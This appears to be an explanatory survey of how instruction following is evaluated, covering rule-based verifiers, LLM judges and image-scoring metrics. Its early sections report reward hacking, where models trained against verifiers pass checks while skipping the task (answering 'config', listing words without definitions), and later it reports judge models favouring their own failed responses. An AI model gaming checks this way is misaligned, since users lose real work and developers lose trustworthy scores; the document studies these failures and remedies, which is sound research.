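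Instruction-following also includes doing the task at all, which IFEval doesn't check. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a degenerate strategy scored 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. A model can learn to behave this way if developers use the verifiers to train it, even though few developers would submit such a system to a leaderboard on purpose.

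### Training against the verifier

Developers can use a verifier's output as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues used this method on a version of Tülu 3 8B and raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%.

Because the reward depends only on the check, a model can learn to satisfy the verifier while neglecting the task. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing what its developers wanted. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which the prompt poses a word problem about a flower shop's profits and asks for a long answer that includes certain keywords, with some of the text highlighted. The trained model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and did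 not try to solve the problem.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026), Yoon, Seo and colleagues scored each of frontier models' responses to IFBench twice. The verifiers checked the added requirement as usual. Then three judge models rated from 1 to 10 how well the response answered the underlying request, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

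Models that scored higher on the verifiers tended to give worse answers. All the models compared answered well when given the request alone, but when the requirement was added, quality fell most in the models with the highest verifier scores. The judges rated DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request 9.33. When the model was also told to include exactly five numbers, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which the judges rated 2.00 and IFBench counted as a success.

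Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since nobody can explain much using only words of prime length. But a response can include five numbers and still explain its subject well. A high IFBench score may therefore come partly from responses that meet the constraints but neglect the request, and Artificial Analysis uses only the verifier scores. This could help explain why some strong general models rank low, although the study doesn't establish it for any particular model.

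A correlation across models doesn't show that training caused the problem, so the researchers also compared models before and after training. In three pairs from the open OLMo 3 family, the version after reinforcement learning met more requirements but gave worse answers. That training also covered other tasks, so the best evidence comes from the researchers' own runs, which used only the verifiers as the reward. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations on about 95,000 prompts. Average verifier scores rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

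Two responses from a model trained this way passed the checks without completing the task. When asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times, the model answered "config". When asked to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with an unusual separator, it listed the four words with no definitions.

### Putting the task back into the reward

The obvious remedy is to add a second signal for the quality of the response. Pyatkin and colleagues gave a bonus to responses that passed the verifier and scored well with a general reward model, and a penalty to those that passed but scored badly. Ratings of the model's general chat responses recovered, but its IFBench score ended at about 30%, losing most of the gain from training on verifiers alone. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) is stricter. A separate check extracts the intent of the instruction, and the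 response gets no reward unless it fulfils that intent and passes every other check.

Both approaches need another model's judgement during training. Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, avoids this. It starts from Bayes' rule:

P(response | request, requirements) ∝ P(requirements | response, request) × P(response | request)

The reward uses the verifier in place of the first factor on the right and omits the second, which is how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone. Including the second factor would lower the reward for "config", which is a very unlikely answer to a question about what a function does.

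The researchers estimated the missing factor by averaging the log-probability that the original model, before reinforcement learning, gave each token of the response. When they rewarded high values directly, the smallest model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict, and its answer quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

So CALIF instead favors responses whose likelihood falls within a range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the requirements and once without. The likelihoods of these two answers, given the request alone, normally set the bottom and top of the range. A response below the range gets the ordinary verifier reward. A response inside it also gets a small bonus if it meets at least one requirement. A response above it gets no reward, which removes the incentive to repeat predictable phrases.

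CALIF raised the average verifier score to 34.64, while answer quality stayed about level at 4.59. The gain in verifier score was less than half that of ordinary training, but some of ordinary training's larger gain came with worse answers. On prompts that went from failing to passing under ordinary training, answer quality dropped by about two points. CALIF also beat the original models on 40 of 45 comparisons across AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, while ordinary training beat them on 14. These benchmarks use rubrics or judge models, so the improvement isn't confined to the verifiers used in training.

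### Requirements for named sections

In LIFT-Bench, the benchmark from *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), a model must write a document on a given topic with a given outline, and most requirements apply to only one named section each. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the section on history must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, trace the event's origins and discuss its importance to the sport. The scoring software finds the section by its heading and checks only that text. A prompt can therefore require German in one section and English in the next, and a document can have up to 80 requirements.

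Requirements about content now also count towards the score. Programs check language, word counts, emoji and capitals, while a judge model checks whether the section covers the required content. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score.

Goldstein and colleagues write that a response that meets every formatting requirement but isn't a meaningful document scores close to zero. Their formula doesn't guarantee this, because the 90% includes the language and keyword checks. In the section on hockey history, one empty German sentence containing "tournament" three times would meet two of the four requirements.

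The training results are more reassuring. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and, separately, on LIFT-Train, a set of 34,258 tasks like those in the benchmark. With IFTrain, the median response on held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 18, and by the end of training 38% of responses earned a high score with fewer than 30 words. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times, the model wrote only "China" and got full marks. With LIFT-Train, median length stayed between 389 and 534 words, and no high-scoring response had fewer than 30 words.

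| Change in score, in points | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Each training set mostly improves scores on its own kind of test. Training on LIFT-Train gives higher scores on the two outside benchmarks, but the differences are small enough that they might not recur if the experiment were repeated.

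Limiting requirements to sections probably isn't what prevents the hacking. Goldstein and colleagues also trained on a version of LIFT-Train with no outline, in which every requirement applied to the whole response, and it didn't collapse either. What it shared with the full version was the content requirements. (The topics still differed from IFTrain's, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

Models scored higher on prompts with sections, even though the prompts without them had far fewer requirements. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 with sections and 0.71 without. Kimi K3, an open model, scored 0.95 and 0.84.

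Those scores depend partly on the judge model. Human annotators checked 305 pairs of a requirement and a response, and found that the response didn't meet the requirement in 78 of them. The judge passed 45 of those 78.

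## Checking text with judge models

Requirements about tone, audience, persona and scope go to a judge model, because nobody can write a rule that decides them. Suppose the harbour prompt also asked for an understated tone, for readers who sail at weekends, for the voice of a retired ferry captain, and for nothing about the company that makes the bag. The evaluator would turn each demand into a yes/no question:

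- Is the tone understated throughout?
- Is the text written for people who sail at weekends?
- Does the narrator sound like a retired ferry captain?
- Does the text leave out the company?

The judge receives the prompt, the response and a question, and returns a reason and a verdict. For the duffel description that passed the program checks, a sensible judge would answer yes on tone and scope and no on persona, because the text has no identifiable speaker. Audience is harder to judge because the text mentions weekends by the water and a ferry ticket, but never sailing.

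Judge prompts usually include rules for awkward cases. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a criterion with several parts fails if any part fails, but a response needn't include every example in a list that begins with "such as". For criteria that describe faults, "yes" means the response has the fault. The judge writes its critique before its verdict, because the critique can influence the verdict only if it comes first.

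### InFoBench and its ratio

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of this method. It has 500 instructions and 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction, which has eight questions, asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. If even one review runs to two sentences, the answer to the question about review length is no.

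The score is called the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio:

DRFR = (sum of all verdicts *r*ᵢⱼ) ÷ (sum of all *m*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the response to instruction *i* meets requirement *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *m*ᵢ is the number of requirements in instruction *i*. This is the requirement-level rate, so instructions with more requirements count for more. If a model meets both requirements of one instruction and four of the eight in another, its DRFR is 6/10, or 60%, while its average per instruction is 75%.

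Three experts graded five models' responses to 50 of the instructions, first with a score from 1 to 5 and then with the yes/no questions. They agreed more about which of two models had done better when they used the questions. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28 for the scores and 0.53 for the questions. The experts always gave the scores first, so part of the increase in agreement may come from reading the responses a second time.

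GPT-4 then answered the same questions and matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowdworkers. GPT-4 took an hour and cost $19.40, compared with $1,416 for the experts' time.

In all six mistakes that Qin and colleagues analyse, GPT-4 passed something that should have failed. One response to a request for a random string of 20 characters described its string as "a 20 character random alphanumeric string", but the string had only 17. Another response merely restated a request for an eviction notice, yet GPT-4 judged that "the notice" included the tenant's name.

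Changing the judge also changes the scores. When a newer version of GPT-4 did the grading, all six models in the main comparison scored four to six points lower, though their ranking stayed the same. A DRFR of 85% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it.

### One question per call or the whole list

An evaluator can send the judge questions one at a time or all at once. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, shows its judge one criterion at a time so that the judge can't offset a failure on one criterion with a success on another. Psychologists call a related problem the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others.

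Judge models show halo effects, but perhaps no more than people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 models as essay graders. Their average halo effect was stronger than a human baseline, but that baseline came from a different set of essays. On two sets graded by both models and people, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters.

A verdict on one criterion can also change depending on which other criteria are on the list. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-32B judged medical conversations against up to ten criteria each, both all together and one at a time. The two modes gave the same verdict on a single criterion 88.7% of the time, but the same full set of verdicts for only 36% of responses. Repeated runs in the same mode agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation doesn't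 explain the difference.

A changed verdict isn't necessarily worse. Qwen3-32B agreed with the reference verdicts from GPT-4.1 slightly more often when given separate questions (83.0%) than when given the whole list (81.5%), while the smaller Qwen3-8B agreed more often when given the whole list (77.3% against 72.9%).

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) provide better evidence in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* because they compared the verdicts with human labels. They ran three inexpensive 2026 models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, from nine sets of essays, exam answers and chatbot replies. Asking about each criterion separately required 4.9 times as many requests as asking about all of them together, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the judge has to write about every criterion either way.

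Accuracy differed significantly in only four of the 27 comparisons. Using the whole list improved accuracy in two and reduced it in two. Yet between 12% and 24% of individual verdicts changed, some probably because of ordinary variation between runs. The choice therefore matters little for an average over thousands of verdicts, but it can matter a lot to someone who wants to know what is wrong with one response.

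### Yes or no, a scale, and reference answers

InFoBench's experts agreed more on yes/no questions than on scores. It is less clear whether judge models are also more consistent on yes/no questions. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both modes 88.7% of the time on yes/no criteria, and about 70% to 72% of the time on two datasets with five-point scales. But a five-point scale offers more ways to disagree. With a correction for chance and credit for near misses, the two larger models were still more consistent on the yes/no criteria, but the two smaller ones were less consistent. The datasets also covered different subjects, so the format may not be the cause of these differences.

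Another problem with a scale is that the judge and the human raters must share a sense of what each level means. On one set of learners' essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, Luna graded an average of 1.28 levels lower than people did and gave exactly the human mark only 14% of the time. Human raters matched one another's marks 51% of the time. The researchers suggest that the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions.

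A yes/no verdict doesn't show how closely a text follows an instruction. If the instruction asks for an understated description and the response is understated except for one gushing sentence, the judge must either pass or fail it, and two careful readers could reasonably disagree about which.

An evaluator can also give the judge a reference answer. For facts, the evaluator can put the answer in the question, as in the criterion that names Ottawa. KWBench's judge can run code to compare a calculation with stored figures. A reference is riskier for tone or persona, because many different texts could succeed and the judge might mark one down for differing from the reference. The judges in InFoBench and IF-RewardBench (below) grade without reference answers, so neither benchmark measures how much a reference would help.

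### How good the judges are

LLMBar, published in 2024, was an early test of whether judges can recognise instruction following. It has 419 instructions, each with two outputs, and the judge must pick the one that people preferred. The best judges now score close to 90% on its adversarial part, which is meant to mislead them. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that LLMBar's design is flawed because the preferred output may still break the instruction, and the other may follow it completely.

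*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 842 instructions that have an average of 5.4 requirements each. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 are conversations and 247 include a system prompt. Sixteen models wrote the 6,011 responses, but all the responses to any one instruction came from the same model, so that differences in style wouldn't reveal the answer. Existing verifiers checked some requirements. For the rest, two annotators judged each response independently, and an inspector resolved their disagreements.

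The benchmark tests whether a judge can check each requirement on a list and rank several responses to the same instruction. One response ranks above another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. For example, one instruction asks for a meaningful sentence of at least eight words that uses no more than ten different letters, along with a list of those letters. "I see three green trees in the street", with its letters listed, meets every requirement. "She sees bees at the tree" uses few enough letters, but it is too short and has no list. "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat" is long enough and has a list, but it uses 13 letters. The first response ranks above the other two, but neither of those ranks above the other, so the benchmark doesn't test the judge on that pair.

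Wen and colleagues tested 14 general language models and eight reward models as judges. The table gives results for some of the general models using a checklist that people had corrected. The violation score is an F1 score for unmet requirements. The ranking score (Kendall's tau) is 1 if the judge orders every pair correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it reverses every pair.

| Judge | Finding violations | Ranking responses |
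|---|---|---|
| People | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.660 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.628 | 0.519 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.335 | 0.238 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.151 | 0.094 |

All the judges score much higher at recognising requirements that were met, with F1 scores from 0.75 to 0.91, but these scores are misleading because about three-quarters of the requirements in the data were met. A judge that passed everything would score roughly 0.85. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

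The judges did best on numbers and formatting and worst on style and situation (adopting a role or fitting a scenario). They were also furthest behind people on style and situation, which are the requirements for which an evaluator most needs a judge. Chains and conditional branches were harder to grade than simple lists of requirements, as were responses from stronger models compared with those from weak ones.

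More computation helped some judges. GLM-4.6's ranking score rose from 0.422 to 0.484 when it judged each response five times and the majority verdict was used. The score fell to 0.284 when its reasoning mode was switched off.

Wen and colleagues also had judges compare responses in pairs without a checklist, which takes 28 comparisons for eight responses. General models ranked the responses less accurately this way. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 0.519 to 0.456, and GLM-4.6's fell from 0.422 to 0.270. The best of the reward models, which also worked without the checklist, scored 0.133. The comparison somewhat favored judging with the checklist, because the checklist told the judges what to look for and the correct ranking was itself based on it.

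Some of the worst results came from prompts in which the developer's instructions, given in the system prompt, contradicted the user's. In one case, the system prompt required a single sentence and the user asked for at least two. The benchmark treats the system prompt as binding, but GPT-5-mini chose the response that obeyed the user. On instructions from the source of most of these conflicts, GLM-4.6 scored −0.568, far worse than chance. However, the judges' prompt told them to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions better" and never mentioned that the system prompt took priority. An evaluator could add this rule to the judges' prompt before attributing the errors to the model.

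Comparison did better in a more practical test, in which judges had to pick the best of eight new responses to each of 300 requests. Eight of the 12 general models picked better responses by comparing pairs than by using a checklist. GPT-5-mini's picks met 85.7% of the requirements with comparisons and 83.8% with the checklist. This may be because a checklist gives the same score to any two responses that meet the same number of requirements, and the researchers averaged over tied responses, whereas repeated comparisons usually produce a single winner. So a checklist seems better for finding what a response got wrong, while comparison may be slightly better for choosing which response to send.

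### Combining a judge with programs and logic

Judge models are also used for checks that programs do better. Su and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 tends to estimate a text's word count instead of counting the words. Their system, NSVIF, uses code for such checks. It is neuro-symbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network (the language model) with symbolic logic.

A language model first extracts the requirements from the prompt and writes a logical formula that connects them. Suppose the harbour prompt asks for a product description of 80 to 120 words and adds that, if the text mentions a price, it must also mention the guarantee. The formula would be:

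description ∧ length ∧ (price → guarantee)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". For requirements that code can check, such as length, the model then writes a short Python program. For those that depend on meaning, such as whether the text is a product description, it writes a question for a judge. Z3, a standard logic solver, then puts the verdicts into the formula. The duffel text is a 91-word description that mentions no price, so the last part of the formula holds automatically and the response passes. When a response fails, the system reports which requirement it broke.

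To test NSVIF, the researchers built VIFBench, which has 820 English writing tasks, each paired with a text. The text follows the instruction in 391 cases and fails to in 429. Each instruction has two to ten requirements, drawn from eight types that code can check and two that need a judge (topic and tone). They first made sure that a text met its instruction, then altered the instruction so that the text no longer met it.

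GPT-4.1 as an ordinary judge was 57.4% accurate, because it passed 347 of the 429 texts that should have failed. NSVIF, using the same model, passed 23 of them and was 95.0% accurate. In those 23 cases, GPT-4.1 had altered the text while sending it to the checking program, and the altered version met the requirements.

That gain slightly overstates NSVIF's advantage because the ordinary judge gave one verdict on the whole instruction, unlike the judges in InFoBench and IF-RewardBench. A fairer comparison is with a version of NSVIF that kept the list of requirements and the solver but asked the judge about every requirement. It reached 84.1%, so using code added about 11 points. Code also had an advantage because most of VIFBench's requirement types suit it. The researchers chose topic and tone as the least subjective requirements about meaning, so the results are little evidence of how well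 NSVIF checks persona or audience.

The method needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was 60.4% and the F1 score was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the ordinary judge. The small model put at least one requirement in the wrong category for 508 of the 820 instructions. For instance, it checked whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

### Position, length and favoritism

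Judges that compare two responses may favor the first or the second because of its position. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice with the order swapped. Grading one response at a time removes this problem, but if the judge answers a list of questions about the response, their order can matter. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, shuffling the list left all of Qwen3-14B's scores unchanged for only 26% of responses to science questions. Those scores used a 0–4 scale, and yes/no verdicts might be steadier. Asking one question about one response per call avoids both kinds of position bias.

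Judges also tend to prefer longer responses. Asking about a single requirement should reduce this bias, although a long text has more passages that a lenient judge could accept as meeting the requirement. In IF-RewardBench, the better responses are almost the same length as the worse ones, which protects its results from length bias but also means they can't show whether judges have it.

There is direct evidence on whether judges favor their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge one another's responses, and their own, on IFEval, where a program supplies the correct verdict. They looked only at requirements that a response had failed and calculated

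self-preference = (share of its own failures the judge passes) ÷ (share of unrelated models' failures it passes)

A value of 1 means no favoritism. Eleven of the 12 judges scored above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. One was Qwen3 235B, which was 30% more likely to pass its own failed responses. Favoritism was much stronger when judges compared two responses, and about the same when they gave a single numerical score. Yes/no questions therefore reduce favoritism compared with pairwise judging, but don't remove it.

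Self-preference can have a larger effect on subjective criteria. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, it moved models' scores by up to 10 points, measured against the majority vote of five judges. Criteria that describe faults were especially vulnerable.

A majority vote among judges from different companies reduced self-preference on IFEval but did not eliminate it. Voting can't correct mistakes that the judges share, and Rao and Callison-Burch found many of these. They also tested Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasons. It judged the whole collection for six cents, while the three language models cost between $1.84 and $20.59, and it was significantly less accurate in only four of 27 comparisons. On Jev's 84 most confident mistakes on graded scales, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent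 mistakes would have matched about half the time.

Some of those 84 mistakes may not be real errors. Seventy-two came from sets with several human raters, and the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of those.

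## Checking images with similarity scores, object detectors and questions

A program can count the commas in a text directly, but it needs a model to count the cows in a picture, because an image file contains only the colors of its pixels. Every automatic check of an image relies on a model to interpret the picture, so a wrong score may come from an error in that model rather than in the generator.

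### One similarity for the whole image

The simplest method measures how similar the image and the prompt are overall. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed it for grading captions of photographs, and other researchers later used it to grade generated images against their prompts. It relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a single embedding, a list of 512 numbers that works like an arrow with a direction. Training makes the arrows for an image and its own caption point the same way. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is

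CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, text), 0)

Hessel and colleagues multiply the cosine by 2.5 because the values they observed ran from about 0 to 0.4, and multiplying spreads them over the range from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 0.75. The method needs very little computing, since one consumer graphics card could score about 4,000 pairs a minute.

Suppose a generator mixes up the bicycle prompt and draws three plastic bicycles in front of four white cows. Both numbers, the color and the material are wrong, but an accurate caption would contain the same words as the prompt in a different order. CLIP can ignore word order, and Lin (2024) notes in *VQAScore* that it can confuse "The moon is over the cow" with "The cow is over the moon".

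Lin traces the problem to CLIP's training, in which the model learns to match an image with its own caption rather than with a small set of unrelated ones. If the other captions describe beaches and birthday cakes, the model can pick the right one just by recognizing bicycles and cows, so training does little to make it record whether the bicycles or the cows were white.

CLIPScore is better at catching a wrong object. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of captions that differed in one noun phrase, such as "bicycle" in place of "motorcycle", and it gave the correct caption the higher score 87.2% of the time.

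How much the weakness matters depends on which mistakes generators make. *GenEval* compared CLIPScore with human judgments of 1,200 images, 800 of them generated and 400 retrieved from the web. On prompts for two objects in two different colors, where a generator can swap the colors, CLIPScore agreed with people almost as well as GenEval's own scorer, with kappas (agreement beyond chance) of 0.47 and 0.49. Many of the bad images may have lacked an object, which is easier to detect than a swap. The gap was wider on the positions of objects, where CLIPScore matched people on 68% of images and GenEval on 82%. Both comparisons favor CLIPScore, because it gives a number rather than a yes-or-no answer, and the researchers chose the cut-off that best fitted the human answers for each type of prompt.

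### Finding the objects

GenEval's scorer replaces the single similarity with separate checks:

1. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and traces the object's outline. The scorer keeps those found with a confidence above 0.3.
2. If the prompt gives a number, the scorer counts the boxes. Detectors tend to report extra boxes when a picture contains several objects of one type, so for these prompts the cut-off rises to 0.9. This change raised the kappa with human answers from 0.37 to 0.65.
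3. If the prompt gives a color, the scorer cuts out the object, paints everything outside its outline gray, and has CLIP choose among ten colors.
4. If the prompt gives a position, the scorer compares the centers of the two boxes.

The image passes only if every check succeeds. The number of objects matters only when the prompt states a number, so a picture of three books and two laptops passes for "a photo of a book and a laptop".

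For positions, let *y* be how far down the image the center of a box is, and *h* the height of the box. Object B is below object A if

*y*(B) > *y*(A) + 0.1 × (*h*(A) + *h*(B))

The last term stops the scorer from treating two nearly level objects as one above the other.

Kamath and colleagues point out that this method would probably fail a correct image of a "suitcase under a table". Suppose the table's box runs from 300 to 700 pixels below the top of the image, and an upright suitcase on the floor between the table's legs has a box from 400 to 700. The table's center is at 500 and the suitcase's is at 550. The image fails because the suitcase's center would have to be lower than 500 + 0.1 × (400 + 300) = 570 to count as below the table.

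The table's box includes the empty space between its legs, where the suitcase is. A suitcase lying flat, 150 pixels high, would pass because its center is at 625 and the threshold is only 555. But a suitcase standing in front of the table could also pass, because an object nearer the camera usually appears lower in the picture.

Flat boxes contain no information about depth, so the scorer can't check "in front of" either, and it has no test for "plastic". At best it could check five of the seven requirements in the bicycle prompt. One of those checks, for the color of the bicycles, would be unreliable because the outline of an object with large gaps, such as a bicycle wheel, can include the background that shows through them.

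GenEval needs only an object detector and CLIP, but the detector covers just 80 types of object and was trained mainly on photographs, so it makes mistakes on clip art. It also makes mistakes on images from newer generators, and an audit by Kamath and colleagues found that GenEval's scores were as much as 17.7 points below human scores.

Newer software removes some of these limits. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the boxes but uses a detector that accepts any object name. A language model supplies alternative names, so the detector looks for a "seabird" and a "large bird" as well as an "albatross". To check a color, SANEval crops each object and asks a vision-language model an open question such as "What color is the dress?", which doesn't reveal the expected answer. SANEval still calculates positions from the centers of the boxes, so it can't judge depth.

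The researchers inspected 24,012 of the detector's boxes and found 96.6% of them correct, but the scores hardly correlated with people's ratings of 500 images. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none, was 0.22 for SANEval and −0.03 for GenEval. SANEval's correlation fell to 0.10 when the researchers stopped rounding the average human rating. The inspection covered only the boxes the detector returned, so objects it missed may partly explain the weak correlation.

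### Asking questions about the image

Object detectors can identify only which objects are present and where they are. *TIFA* instead grades images in three steps using questions, which can cover anything in a prompt, including materials, actions and weather.

First, a language model (GPT-3, in 2023) picks out each element of the prompt and writes two questions about it. For "four" in the bicycle prompt, these might be "Are there four bicycles?", with the answer yes, and "How many bicycles are there?", with a choice of numbers. Next, a second language model tries to answer the questions from the prompt alone, and the software discards any on which the two models disagree. Finally, a vision-language model answers the remaining questions from the image. The score is the share it answers as the prompt implies:

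TIFA = (number of matching answers) ÷ (number of questions)

If each of the seven requirements has one question and an image fails only the question about the number of cows, its score is 6/7, or about 0.86.

In a test on 800 images from five generators, TIFA's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. TIFA took about 1.6 seconds per image, which was roughly a hundred times as long as CLIPScore, though on different hardware, but still less time than generating the image.

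The researchers also had people answer 1,029 of the questions. The vision-language model they recommended gave the same answer as people 84.5% of the time. When its answer counted against an image, the image was at fault more than three-quarters of the time. That proportion applies to the generators of the time, which made many mistakes. As generators improve, fewer images have faults, so the model's mistakes make up a larger share of the failures it reports.

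The language model that writes the questions can also make mistakes, though DSG makes fewer. Kamath and colleagues note that TIFA's questions may not cover everything in more complex prompts. TIFA also counts only the final answer, not how confident the judge is, so a judge that is 51% sure there are three cows adds as much to the score as one that is 99% sure.

### One question and a probability

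VQAScore avoids both problems by putting the whole prompt into a single question. Before a vision-language model writes a token of its answer, it computes a probability for every token it could write. VQAScore is the probability that the answer is "Yes". With the wording from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), the bicycle prompt gives

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show 'four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows'? Please answer yes or no.")

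This takes one question per image, however many requirements the prompt has, and no other model has to write the questions.

Lin prefers it partly because models trained to write text about images have to get word order right, so they can't rely on the shortcut that CLIP learns. Lin also argues that a probability is more precise than a mark. Models asked to grade an image out of 100 tend to give most images similar marks, such as 90, whether or not they match the prompt.

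The third reason is that splitting a prompt introduces errors. For a prompt about someone talking happily on the phone while another person sits angrily, DSG produced the question "Is there another person?" Lin calls this irrelevant, which seems too strong, since the picture does need two people. But the first person isn't identified in the question, and a list of such questions can leave it unclear which person should be angry.

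VQAScore can also improve a generator's output without changing the generator. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) generated several images for each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from nine candidates this way significantly raised human ratings. For this use, the score only needs to rank the images correctly.

Like CLIPScore, though, VQAScore gives no clue to what went wrong.

### A probability for each requirement

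In December 2025 Kamath and colleagues introduced Soft-TIFA, which combines TIFA's separate questions with VQAScore's probabilities. They wrote it for GenEval 2, whose prompts come from templates, so the same templates can produce exactly one question for each requirement and none gets left out. For each question, the judge's probability for the right answer becomes that requirement's score, *p*. There are two ways to average the scores of *N* requirements:

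arithmetic mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

geometric mean = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*N*)

Suppose the bicycle image has two cows instead of three. The judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on six questions and 0.10 on the seventh, about the number of cows. The arithmetic mean is (6 × 0.95 + 0.10) ÷ 7, or about 0.83. The geometric mean is (0.95⁶ × 0.10)^(1/7), or about 0.69.

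The 0.83 estimates the share of requirements the image meets, and the true share is 0.86. The 0.69 is meant to reflect whether the image meets the whole prompt, because a low score on any one requirement lowers it sharply.

Two other images show how the averages differ:

| Probabilities of the right answers | TIFA | Arithmetic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 0.95, one at 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
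| Six at 0.95, one at 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| All seven at 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The geometric mean clearly separates an image with one definite mistake from one where the judge is slightly unsure throughout, whereas their arithmetic means can be almost the same.

If the seven answers were independent, the probability that the image meets the whole prompt would be their product, which is only about 0.07 for the first image. The geometric mean is the seventh root of that product, so it is on the scale of a single answer and isn't the probability for the whole prompt. One failure also lowers the geometric mean less in a longer prompt. With one answer at 0.10 and the rest at 0.95, it is 0.45 for a prompt with three requirements and 0.76 for one with ten, although both images fail.

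Kamath and colleagues measured each method's agreement with people using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image that people judged to meet its whole prompt than to a randomly chosen image that they judged to fail. A method that guesses gets 50%, and one that always orders the pair correctly gets 100%. The table gives the results on GenEval 2, with Qwen3-VL as the judge for every method. A language model had expanded the prompts for some of the images before the generator received them.

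| AUROC (%) | Original prompts | Expanded prompts | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA, geometric | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic | 92.8 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| VQAScore | 93.5 | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| TIFA | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.6 |

The geometric version therefore puts about 5.5% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 7.6% for VQAScore and 8.4% for TIFA. VQAScore with a proprietary judge, GPT-4o, didn't close the gap, reaching 91.2%. The improvement is modest and comes from prompts that suit the method. A benchmark without templates would need a language model to write the questions, which could bring back TIFA's omissions. Soft-TIFA's judges were also stricter than people about verbs, such as one animal chasing another.

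AUROC measures how well scores rank images, so a metric with a high AUROC can still give scores that are too high or too low. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's average geometric score was 44.6%, but people passed 31.0% of its images for the same prompts.

A scoring method can also become less reliable when its judge model is old. Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with three generations of Qwen as the judge. VQAScore agreed closely with human judgments on generators older than the judge, but less so on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, perhaps because questions about a single detail are easier to answer about unfamiliar kinds of images. The researchers warn that Soft-TIFA could still drift from human judgments over a longer period.

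### Prompts of a hundred words or more

GenEval 2's prompts have at most ten requirements, while a designer's brief can have dozens. CLIP's text network accepts only 77 tokens, so everything after the first few sentences of a long brief has no effect on the CLIPScore.

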